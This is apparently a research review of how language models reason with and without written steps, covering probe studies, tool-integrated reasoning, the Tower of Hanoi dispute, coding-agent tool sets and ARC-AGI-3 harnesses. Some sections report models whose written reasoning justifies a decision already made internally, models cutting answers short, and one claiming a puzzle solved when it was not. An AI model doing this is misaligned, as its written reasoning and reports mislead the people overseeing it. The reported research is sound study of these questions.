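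Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. For another set of 60 rearrangements, a fixed number of layers is enough for lists of any length, but networks that answered immediately scored only 25% on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the problem in which order doesn't matter and guessed among the four remaining possibilities. Written steps can therefore help a network in practice even when it could in theory solve the problem without them.

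### How much recent models do without writing

He, Fan and colleagues also gave the first set of rearrangements to Qwen3 models, as rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. With its full reasoning, Qwen3-32B named the correct final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. When the models had to answer without reasoning, none exceeded 3%. The theorems don't explain why the models needed to write, because four table lookups in a row should fit within the dozens of layers in such a network, and the models did just as badly on versions of the task that can be done in parallel.

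Results on arithmetic also depend heavily on the model. Qwen3.5-397B does well at four-digit multiplication without writing anything, but it got almost none of the nested arithmetic problems right when Baherwani and colleagues tested it. A network can compute the many small products in a multiplication in parallel, while most nested operations need the result of an earlier one. Yet GPT-5.5 solves nearly all of the same nested problems, so a single pass can be enough for them too.

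Without writing out its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 solves half of the mathematics problems that, according to Redwood Research, would take a typical entrant in the AIME competition 3.5 minutes. Most people would need longer to solve them.

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* extends this measure to other subjects. Without written reasoning, the length of problem that models solve half the time has doubled every 246 to 387 days, depending on the subject. An earlier estimate for software tasks, in which models could write as they worked, was a doubling every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because the tasks differ and some of the questions answered without writing test memory more than reasoning.

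The simplest multistep problem of this kind combines two facts. One of Redwood Research's questions asks which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. According to Redwood Research, Gemini 3 Pro immediately answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions. The older Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%.

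These figures don't suggest a sudden limit. A three-fact question requires two links, one more than a two-fact question. If each link worked 60% of the time, independently of the other, Gemini 3 Pro would get 36% of the three-fact questions right, which is close to its actual score. The same calculation for Opus 4 gives about 10%.

A model can also answer such a question correctly without combining facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may answer "United States" because her name and the country often appear together in its training data, or because the country is a common answer. They therefore left out questions where the name in the question and the answer might have appeared together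 in training.

Another way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned on made-up facts, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, failed to combine two of those facts without writing out the intermediate step, but could combine a made-up fact with a real one. Both tasks need the same number of steps, so a shortage of layers can't explain the difference. It may matter where in the network training stores a fact. For instance, if the network can look up the second fact only in its early layers, the result of the first lookup arrives too late to use.

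### Finding the point where the answer is settled

A model following the ball might write the cup numbers 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 5 and then add, "So the ball is under cup 5. Let me go through that once more." If the answer is already settled, the second run-through plays no part in finding it. With only one swap in the list, the model might find the answer without any of the writing.

An experimenter can look for the dividing line by stopping the model and making it answer at once. If it stops after 5, 5, 4, the network has to do the last three swaps in one pass, and it may well succeed. A correct answer at this point therefore shows only that the remaining work fits into a single pass. The model may not have worked out where the ball ends up before it was stopped.

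He, Fan and colleagues used this method on reasoning models. On AIME 2024, replacing Qwen3-32B's reasoning with filler lowered its accuracy by 82 percentage points. When they kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of the reasoning, the model answered 13%, 33% and 60% of the problems correctly. The kept text already contained the answer to 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. So the model could generally answer only after writing the answer down, which is strong evidence that it needed the earlier steps.

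Shuffling the sentences of the finished reasoning changed accuracy by less than 5 points. Once a sentence states the result, the model only has to find that sentence, so the order of the steps may still have mattered when the model wrote them. Shuffling individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the reasoning, although a third or more of the shuffled texts still contained the answer. He, Fan and colleagues attribute this to the work of putting the tokens back in order. A simpler explanation is that nothing in a scrambled text marks which number is the answer.

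In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern on easier questions. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions, and compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the first part of its reasoning. First, they stopped the model and made it answer. Second, they used a probe, a small classifier trained to read the answer from the model's internal states. Third, they had a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and report whether the reasoning had committed to an answer.

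On MMLU, the test of general knowledge, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, long before a choice was apparent in the text. In one question about the meaning of a historical term, the probe's confidence was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout.

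On GPQA Diamond, a difficult set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA, which fits their conclusion that the model's reasoning on the harder questions is genuine. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA, a much weaker contrast between the two benchmarks. Because the measure compares only rates of improvement, it would be zero if the probe stayed ahead by a constant amount.

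One model may need written steps to reach an answer that another can reach without them. When smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs answered the MMLU questions, their answers were harder to predict at the start of the reasoning. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half.

A probe's high confidence doesn't always mean that the model's answer is settled. One MMLU question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe predicted an answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as DeepSeek-R1 worked through the options. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. Stopping the model when the probe reached 90% would have ended its reasoning before it made this change.

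Such cases seem to be uncommon. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, a 95% confidence threshold kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half of the tokens, although the paper's abstract gives that saving as 30%. So even on hard questions, a good part of the text may come after the answer is available.

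### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how reasoning models decide whether to call an outside tool. A simple probe could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. To test whether the signal the probe read affected the decision, they pushed the model's internal states along the direction the probe had found. This flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

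This is better evidence that the decision came first, at least where the flips were frequent. At the low end of the range, the early state had little influence on what the model finally did. The result also doesn't carry over to long calculations, because a network can decide in one pass whether to call a tool.

Sometimes, though, a probe can predict a model's decision well only at the end of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) tests how well a probe predicts one decision at several points in the reasoning of models that can abstain from acting. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, barely above the 0.63 achieved from the text alone. At the end, its score rose to 0.976.

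That jump is hard to interpret because the model may have written down its decision by the end of the reasoning, and the probe may only be detecting that text. The flat stretch is more informative, since it gives no sign of a hidden early decision. But a probe can miss information that the network stores in an unfamiliar form. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, simple probes that looked at one token at a time did no better than guessing, while probes that combined many tokens succeeded.

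### Reaching the answer sooner or stopping sooner

If much of the written reasoning doesn't help the model reach its answer, a prompt that asks for brevity might remove that text and let the model reach the answer in fewer tokens. Finished replies can't show whether this happens, because a model that writes less may just have stopped reasoning sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, therefore compared pairs of runs on the same question after the same number of tokens. If a run was unfinished at that point, they stopped it and recorded which answer the model favored.

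On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, Qwen3-14B got 50% of questions right with no reasoning, 60% after 512 tokens of reasoning, 71% after 2,048 and 77% after 8,192. Replacing its reasoning with reasoning about another question lowered its accuracy by 18 points, so the gain came from the content of the reasoning and not just its length. Reasoning may have added little on the half of the questions that the model could already answer in one pass.

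A prompt with an instruction to be concise and a token limit shortened Qwen3-14B's reasoning by 12% to 17%. It mostly made the model stop sooner, and didn't consistently improve the answers available after a given number of tokens. The size of the limit had little effect on length. On GPQA Diamond, raising the limit from 512 to 16,384 tokens increased the typical length only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

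A different instruction asked the model to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer. After 512 tokens on MMLU-Pro, this instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, partly because more runs had finished by then. Among pairs in which both runs were still unfinished, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.6 to 5.0. The instruction had therefore changed the reasoning process slightly, making unfinished reasoning more useful. After 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

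Carlon and colleagues also tested the effort setting of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which the models were trained to follow. They compared finished runs at low or medium effort with high-effort runs on the same questions, cut off at the same length. The finished runs were 15 to 26 points more accurate. This gap compares finished reasoning with interrupted reasoning, so it doesn't show that low effort makes reasoning more efficient. After 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished. Where neither run had finished, the differences were small and could have been chance. Given time to finish, high effort could reach higher accuracy than the lower settings.

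Finishing early also made the model very confident in some wrong answers. It gave the correct option a probability below one in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, compared with 0.2% to 12% of the interrupted high-effort runs.

More reasoning doesn't reliably undo such a commitment. Carlon and colleagues took unfinished Qwen reasoning that pointed to a wrong answer and let the model continue at length. The model reached the right answer in 27% to 38% of cases, compared with 20% to 30% when it had to answer immediately. It kept the original wrong answer in 36% to 56% of cases.

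## Code interpreters and other tools: when part of the work is done outside the model

One mathematics competition problem concerns polygons that have m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b, with every corner on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. A model with 8 billion parameters and access to a Python interpreter turned the geometry into an equation that must have a solution between 0 and 1. It then wrote a short program to test the equation for all 10,000 pairs. Software outside the model ran the program and pasted its output, 940, into the text, and the model gave that number as its answer.

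*Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives this as an example of a strategy that is out of reach with text alone. The model did the geometry and the interpreter ran the 10,000 tests, so this is system extension. In principle, though, a model could write out every test, because a suitable network with enough written steps can do whatever an ordinary computer does in reasonable time. Anyone who claims that the interpreter makes new answers possible has to explain what stops the model from writing out the tests.

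### A theorem about what a tool adds

Lin and Xu compare two versions of the same model, one limited to text and one that can call a tool. They consider whole replies, including anything the tool returns. For a threshold ε, a version's *empirical support* on a problem is the set of replies that it produces with a probability of at least ε. Their theorem is that for some threshold and some family of problems,

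supp_ε(text only) ⊂ supp_ε(with tool)

In other words, the version with the tool can produce everything that the text-only version produces at that rate, and something more.

The proof has two parts. The first argues that the tool takes nothing away, because a model can decline to call it and write any reply that the text-only version could write. The second constructs a problem that needs the tool. The answer is the output of a *random oracle*, an imaginary black box that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. The version with the tool asks the oracle. The text-only version has to guess the string, so for a correct reply

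P(text only) = P(with tool) × 2^(−m)

If m is 20 and the version with the tool gives that reply 80% of the time, the text-only version gives it less than once in a million attempts, so a 1% threshold separates the two.

The first part proves less than the theorem needs. Suppose the text-only version writes a particular solution in 1% of its attempts. If the other version calls its tool in 90% of its attempts, it may write that solution in only 0.1% of them. With a threshold of 0.5%, adding the tool has then removed that solution from the replies that count. The theorem still holds because it claims only that suitable problems exist, such as ones where the text-only version has no reply above the threshold. It doesn't rule out a tool making a model worse.

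The second part depends entirely on the chosen problem. A random oracle holds information that exists nowhere else, so a model could not recover it by reasoning. A private database is similar, but a Python interpreter holds no such information. Lin and Xu treat the oracle as an idealized version of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a string of 256 bits. But SHA-256 is a published procedure, and a model that wrote out each step correctly could compute it without a tool. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a model could reach the same answer as an interpreter through text alone.

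### The cost of writing everything out

A second theorem addresses this with a token budget. Lin and Xu count the tokens in the prompt, the model's own text, and everything that passes to and from the tool. A strategy is feasible if the model has any chance of carrying it out within the budget. A program that checks every number up to N takes a few dozen tokens whether N is ten or ten million, while a model that writes out each check needs tokens in proportion to N. So for any budget, there is some N at which the strategy is feasible only with the tool. (The theorem as printed has one problem size that works for every budget, but the proof chooses the size after the budget, which is the only order that works.)

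This explains why the polygon problem is hard without an interpreter, but the result is about which strategies a model can carry out, not which answers it can reach. For example, a program can add the numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 in a loop. A model could not write out ten million additions, but it could get the same total, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which Lin and Xu would count as a different strategy.

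"Any chance" is also a very weak requirement. A network gives every token some probability, so even an untrained one has a tiny chance of printing the right program. The theorem therefore compares only the lengths of two texts, not how often a model will write either of them. The saving in length can also disappear when the answer is long, because the tool's output counts toward the budget if it returns to the model.

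### The same model with and without an interpreter

Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, once with a Python interpreter and once with text only. Their main comparison used pass@k with up to 256 replies per problem, each at most 16,384 tokens long. The test problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad problems.

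| Problems | One try, text only → with interpreter | 256 tries, text only → with interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% → 78.3% | 90.0% → 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% → 68.4% | 86.7% → 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9% → 51.3% | 68.4% → 82.0% |

Extra tries hardly help the text-only version catch up on Omni-MATH, which counts against the view that the interpreter only changes which answers appear. The gap is 15 points with one try and 14 with 256, and eight tries with the interpreter do about as well as 256 without it. About 15% of the problems were solvable within 256 tries only with the interpreter, and about 2% only without it. The AIME results are much weaker evidence because each set has 30 problems and the gaps at 256 tries are just two and three problems.

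It is unclear how much of the gap the interpreter causes. The paper describes training both versions, but in the chart of these results, reinforcement learning appears only in the tool version's label, and the other version is labeled just "Qwen3-8B". If the text-only results came from the original model, training explains some of the gap. Earlier comparisons found that such training mostly improves the first try, so it probably can't explain a 14-point gap at 256 tries by itself, but it could have taught the model to finish within the length limit. Running the trained tool version with its interpreter switched off would help separate the two effects.

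Lin and Xu also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate, from 1 to 5, how directly a standard algorithm would solve each Omni-MATH problem. The interpreter helped most on the problems with high ratings. On those rated 2.5 or lower, the model with the interpreter was still about 9 points ahead after 256 tries, which suggests that the interpreter helps with more than calculation. In one of their examples, the model guessed that the answer was √3, tested the guess by using the interpreter to find the roots of several polynomials, and then argued for it algebraically.

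When Lin and Xu changed the training to favor early calls to the code interpreter, the model made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000. It also ran code 3.3 times per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed about the same.

Other studies disagree about what models use code for. In *E-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multistep tasks in commercial products, 11 models gained most from running code when they had to retrieve complete data, filter it by several conditions or compute totals. They gained less when they had to pick the right threshold or work out which step depended on which. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), a model solving competition mathematics used code more often to explore, for instance by computing small cases and looking for a pattern, than to do plain arithmetic. Another language model classified these uses,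 and only for problems that the first model had solved.

The tasks differ enough to explain much of the disagreement. Even when a model uses the interpreter to explore a problem, the interpreter does the computing and the model decides what to compute. But the output becomes part of the model's input, so a surprising result from a small case can change the direction of its later reasoning. When that happens, the tool extends the system and also changes the process inside the model.

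### When a tool call adds nothing

A model can call a tool without needing it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to name the material of a glove in a photograph. It wrote a Python program that only loaded the photograph and displayed it again. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

Guo and colleagues tested DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that run code to examine images. They compared each agent with two alternatives: the same agent instructed not to write code, and a separate model that had never trained on tool calls. For 93% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96% of those that Thyme solved, at least one alternative also succeeded. These figures somewhat overstate the case against tools, because the alternatives had two chances to match one success. Still, the tools might have been necessary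 for only a small set of problems.

Guo and colleagues also edited the agents' records before the final answer, keeping either the code with a blank in place of its result, or the result without the code. On questions about everyday scenes, the correctness of DeepEyesV2's answers stayed the same for 90.0% of questions when it had only its code, 82.8% when it had only the result, and 82.9% when it used no tools. The result alone therefore made no difference to this measure, but code, like other written text, can affect an answer even without a result from the interpreter. For Thyme, the figure was over 99% with either the code or the result alone, compared with 92.4% without tools.

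Tools can also make a model perform worse. *Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) separates the benefit of running a tool from the loss in performance caused by the extra prompt text and by having to follow the rules for calls. When problems contained distracting information, this loss often outweighed the benefit, and models with tools didn't necessarily do better than models that reasoned in writing.

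### The Tower of Hanoi

A puzzle with three pegs became the best-known dispute about what models can do without tools. A stack of disks, largest at the bottom, starts on one peg. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

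M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and in general 2^n − 1. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to print every move and could not use tools. Accuracy fell as the number of disks grew, then dropped to near zero. Near that point, the models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles got harder. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models hadn't developed a general ability to solve such problems.

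The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. Lawsen estimated that each move would take about ten tokens and argued that the longest lists of moves could not fit within the models' output limits, which were 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one list | What Shojaee and colleagues report |
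|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always succeeds |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | First error typically around move 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | First error typically around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | First error sometimes before move 50 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No results in the revised paper |

Lawsen was right about the largest puzzles, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those with more than 12 disks from their revised paper. Even 12 disks could be too many for a model that wrote the list of moves once in its reasoning and again in its answer. But Lawsen concedes that the output limit can't explain the failures with eight disks. He now argues that models choose to stop early. Some had written that they would leave out the remaining moves to keep the answer from getting too long.

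Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves well before the end, whereas stopping early would produce a short list of legal moves. The error rate per move must also be higher in the larger puzzles. A model that made a mistake on one move in 50 would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only 53% of the time (0.98³¹), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved it. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks when it always chose the most likely token, and had 18% accuracy with ordinary sampling, so randomness in choosing tokens isn't the cause, at least for that model.

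Lawsen also found a mistake in another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river by boat. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, yet the models got zero for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases too. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the solution for three pairs takes only 11 moves, so its length can hardly be the problem.

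### Writing the program or making the moves

Lawsen then changed the answer format, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote such functions with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens. He gives no exact scores and says he could not afford enough trials for a reliable estimate.

The new format also changed the task. The program for this puzzle is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model may have memorized it. The program states the rule, and a Lua interpreter then makes the 32,767 moves. Lawsen's result is good evidence that the models knew the rule, but it doesn't show that they could follow it for 255 moves.

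When Shojaee and colleagues put the recursive procedure in the prompt, the models failed at about the same number of disks as without it. A model that already knows the rule would gain nothing from reading it, so this result agrees with Lawsen's finding and suggests that the models' difficulty is in carrying out the rule. Shojaee and colleagues report the same pattern for a puzzle with jumping checkers, but the procedure supplied there was a search that tries moves and backs up from dead ends. Writing out that search could take far more steps than the solution has, so that experiment is a poor test of whether a model can follow instructions.

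Later work found failures that a length limit doesn't explain. *BeyondBench* (2025) shows Qwen3-4B, without a thinking mode, making an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk puzzle. The model continued and at step 63 wrote that all the disks had arrived, although seven disks need at least 127 moves. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models could write up to 30,000 tokens and never reached the limit, so running out of space was not the main cause of their failures. That result doesn't rule out Lawsen's revised explanation, since a model that shortens its answer wouldn't reach the limit either.

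Some researchers ask for the solution in smaller pieces. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) has Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle in stages to shorten each reply. A prompt in *LEAD* (2026) gives the model a position from the middle of the game and tells it not to solve the whole puzzle. If software supplies the current position each time, the model no longer has to track the disks over hundreds of moves. An improvement could then come from the shorter replies or from the software tracking the disks. The latter would be system extension, even though the model has no interpreter.

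### Better commands for the same computer

Developers can also change how a model operates a computer without changing what the computer can do. SWE-agent, a system from 2024, gave models special commands for finding, viewing and editing files. Its developers tested it on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems in which the model must change a program so that hidden tests pass. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that the special commands raised the success rate by 10.7 percentage points over an ordinary command line.

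The commands made it easier for the model to find the relevant lines and describe an edit. The gain didn't come from new information or a more powerful machine, because an ordinary command line can already read and change any file. Some of the gain may still be system extension, if a command does work the model would otherwise do, such as checking an edit for errors.

Newer models seem to need less help of this kind. Yang and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent, a later system with about 100 lines of code that gives the model only a command line, has solved more than 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Since the models and the problem sets differ, this doesn't show that special commands no longer matter.

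Yang and colleagues compared tool sets more directly, using two commercial coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5). Each agent worked with its full set of tools, with a command line and no special editing tools, or with a single tool that ran code. The agents attempted 100 SWE-bench problems and 93 computing tasks, three times each. For each agent and task type, success rates with the three tool sets differed by less than three percentage points, and none of the main differences was statistically significant.

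The single tool did lower costs, cutting Claude's by 25% on the computing tasks and Codex's by 20% on SWE-bench compared with the cheapest alternative. Codex often combined several lookups in one program. Claude wrote 40% more tokens on SWE-bench with the single tool, apparently because it had to express each edit as a program. Yang and colleagues could not turn off Codex's editing tool, so they told Codex not to use it, and Codex nearly always complied.

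The similar success rates suggest that these agents can now work around an awkward set of commands, though they use more tokens to do so. The models of 2024 failed at this more often. The results don't show that tools are unnecessary, because the agents could run code under all three arrangements.

### Whose ability it is

People who agree that a model wrote a correct Lua program and an interpreter made 32,767 legal moves can still disagree about what solved the puzzle. Philosophers had a similar argument about people long before language models could write programs.

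In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps important facts in a notebook. He looks up a museum's address there, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Their principle is that a process we would call cognitive inside the head should also count as cognitive when it happens outside. They also discuss Tetris players who rotate a falling shape on the screen instead of in their heads. This is closer than Otto's notebook to what an interpreter does for a model.

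Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what it says. By those standards, an interpreter is a good candidate for part of the system that solves the puzzle if it comes with a product, runs whenever the model calls it, and returns results that the model relies on. An interpreter that an evaluator connects for one experiment is a much weaker candidate. Harding and Sharadin make a similar distinction for a more practical reason, with the rule that whatever counts as part of a model should stay fixed across evaluations.

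Adams and Aizawa objected in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a close causal connection to a mind doesn't make something part of that mind. A pencil may be essential to a long multiplication without doing any thinking. They also hold that cognition involves states that have meaning in their own right, while the marks in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it. On this view, the interpreter carries out the steps and the model deserves credit only for writing the program.

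Adams and Aizawa's second argument is hard to apply here, because philosophers also disagree about whether a language model's internal states mean anything in their own right. If those states don't, neither the network nor the interpreter has cognition in Adams and Aizawa's sense, and the argument is no reason to draw the boundary of cognition between them. Their argument about causal connection still applies, since the network can depend on an interpreter without having the interpreter's abilities.

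Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools on similar grounds. They compare it to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test their understanding. They also cite the Chinese room, Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for answering in Chinese without understanding the language. But Searle aimed that argument at computer programs in general, so if it is sound, it applies equally to a model that makes all 255 moves itself.

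The exam comparison is stronger, though Shojaee and colleagues did let the models write up to 64,000 tokens, which is like letting students use scrap paper. Written text is also outside the network, but the network still has to work out each new line, whereas an interpreter works out the next position itself. Allowing written reasoning while forbidding code is therefore a reasonable way to test whether a model can carry out a procedure, but a poor way to test what it can accomplish in a product with an interpreter.

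## Memory between steps: one model under two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

When a language model plays a game, a program called a harness calls the model again for each move. The network retains nothing between calls, so the model sees only the earlier text that the harness includes. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same puzzle games under two harnesses that differed mainly in which earlier text they included. Astra scored 62.7% under one and 98.6% under the other.

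### Games without instructions

The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026. According to its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game is played on a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The player has up to five keys, an undo key and the option of clicking on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the rules are or how to win. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones.

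In one game, cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern at the top left. A player who works out what the keys do on the first level needs that knowledge on every level after it, perhaps hundreds of moves later.

The score depends on the number of moves as well as on success. For a completed level it is

S = min( (h / a)², 1.15 )

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is a human baseline. The baseline is roughly the median among those who completed the level, out of ten people playing the game for the first time. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and a model that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. In a six-level game, a model that matches the baseline on two levels and then gets stuck therefore scores (1 + 2)/21,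 or 14%. Only moves count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

At least two people completed every game, but the best commercial model at launch scored 0.5%. A typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, presumably because many testers did not finish every level.

The foundation published 25 of the 135 games. It keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The paper describes the public games as easier than the rest, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, scored higher on the public games (13.3% against 7.8%), which fits the paper's description. Comparing a public score with a semi-private one can mislead, whichever set is harder.

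### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), blamed much of Sol's low score on what the official harness removed between moves. By OpenAI's account, each move went as follows:

1. The software sent the model the current board, with a record of earlier moves and the brief notes that accompanied them.
2. The model reasoned in private, then wrote a visible reply with its next action.
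3. The software carried out the action and kept the visible reply. The private reasoning was gone.
4. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the software deleted the oldest messages.

Suppose the model works out in its private reasoning at move 5 which key turns the bucket, but replies only with the name of a key. At move 6, its input includes the key it pressed but not what it concluded, so it has to interpret the game again. The deletion in step 4 happens later but removes more. A board takes up 4,096 characters at one character per cell, so the history has room for at most 42 boards. By move 60, the boards that showed what the keys do may also be gone.

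*Retained reasoning* changes step 3 by keeping the private reasoning in the conversation, so at move 6 the model can read what it concluded at move 5. With the Responses API, OpenAI's current interface for programmers, a developer only has to send the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI's servers restore the reasoning.

*Compaction* changes step 4. The system replaces a long conversation with a summary and continues from there, instead of deleting the oldest messages. The summary can include a rule about the bucket even after the boards that revealed it are gone.

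With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. Most of the gains from prompts and written reasoning came with longer replies, but here Sol wrote much less, so extra computation before each move can't explain the improvement. OpenAI attributes it to Sol being able to pick up where it had left off instead of working out the game again on every move.

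The squared formula makes the gain look larger than the underlying change. If Sol had completed the same levels in both tests, using about 41% fewer actions would have tripled its score. But it also completed more levels, including all six in a game where no leading model had got past the first. OpenAI does not report how much of the gain came from new levels and how much from shorter solutions.

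OpenAI ran the experiment on its own model and had an interest in the result. The experiment also changed more than two settings, because OpenAI's harness used a different API and a limit of 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers the two limits nearly equal, since most of the text consists of boards and each cell is one token. The token limit still leaves somewhat more room for prose, because one token of prose usually covers several characters.

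### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize now reports results under two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward any notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for GPT-6 Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at each reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

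| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

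Raising reasoning effort from low to max adds 45 points under the Standard harness but hardly changes the score under the Provider Adapter. One explanation is that a model that loses its earlier conclusions has to work them out again on every move, which takes a lot of reasoning, while a model that keeps them needs only a little. Astra scored 34 points higher under the Provider Adapter with effort set to none than under the Standard harness with effort set to max.

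The low score at low effort is odd, because Astra scored twice as high under the Standard harness with reasoning effort set to none. The harness may be responsible. Its instructions, printed in the foundation's paper, tell the model that "your entire reply will be carried to the next turn". A model that doesn't reason in private has to do any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness saves. At low effort, the model may do some of that thinking in private and lose it. The run with effort set to none was also the most expensive in the table, which would be consistent with long replies that the model had to reread on every move. But ARC Prize ran each condition only once, so chance may account for part of the difference.

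In the bottom row, Astra scored 61.5 points higher under the Provider Adapter. If "none" means that Astra did little or no private reasoning, it had little or none to retain, and much of the gain would have to come from compaction or from something else that the adapter preserves.

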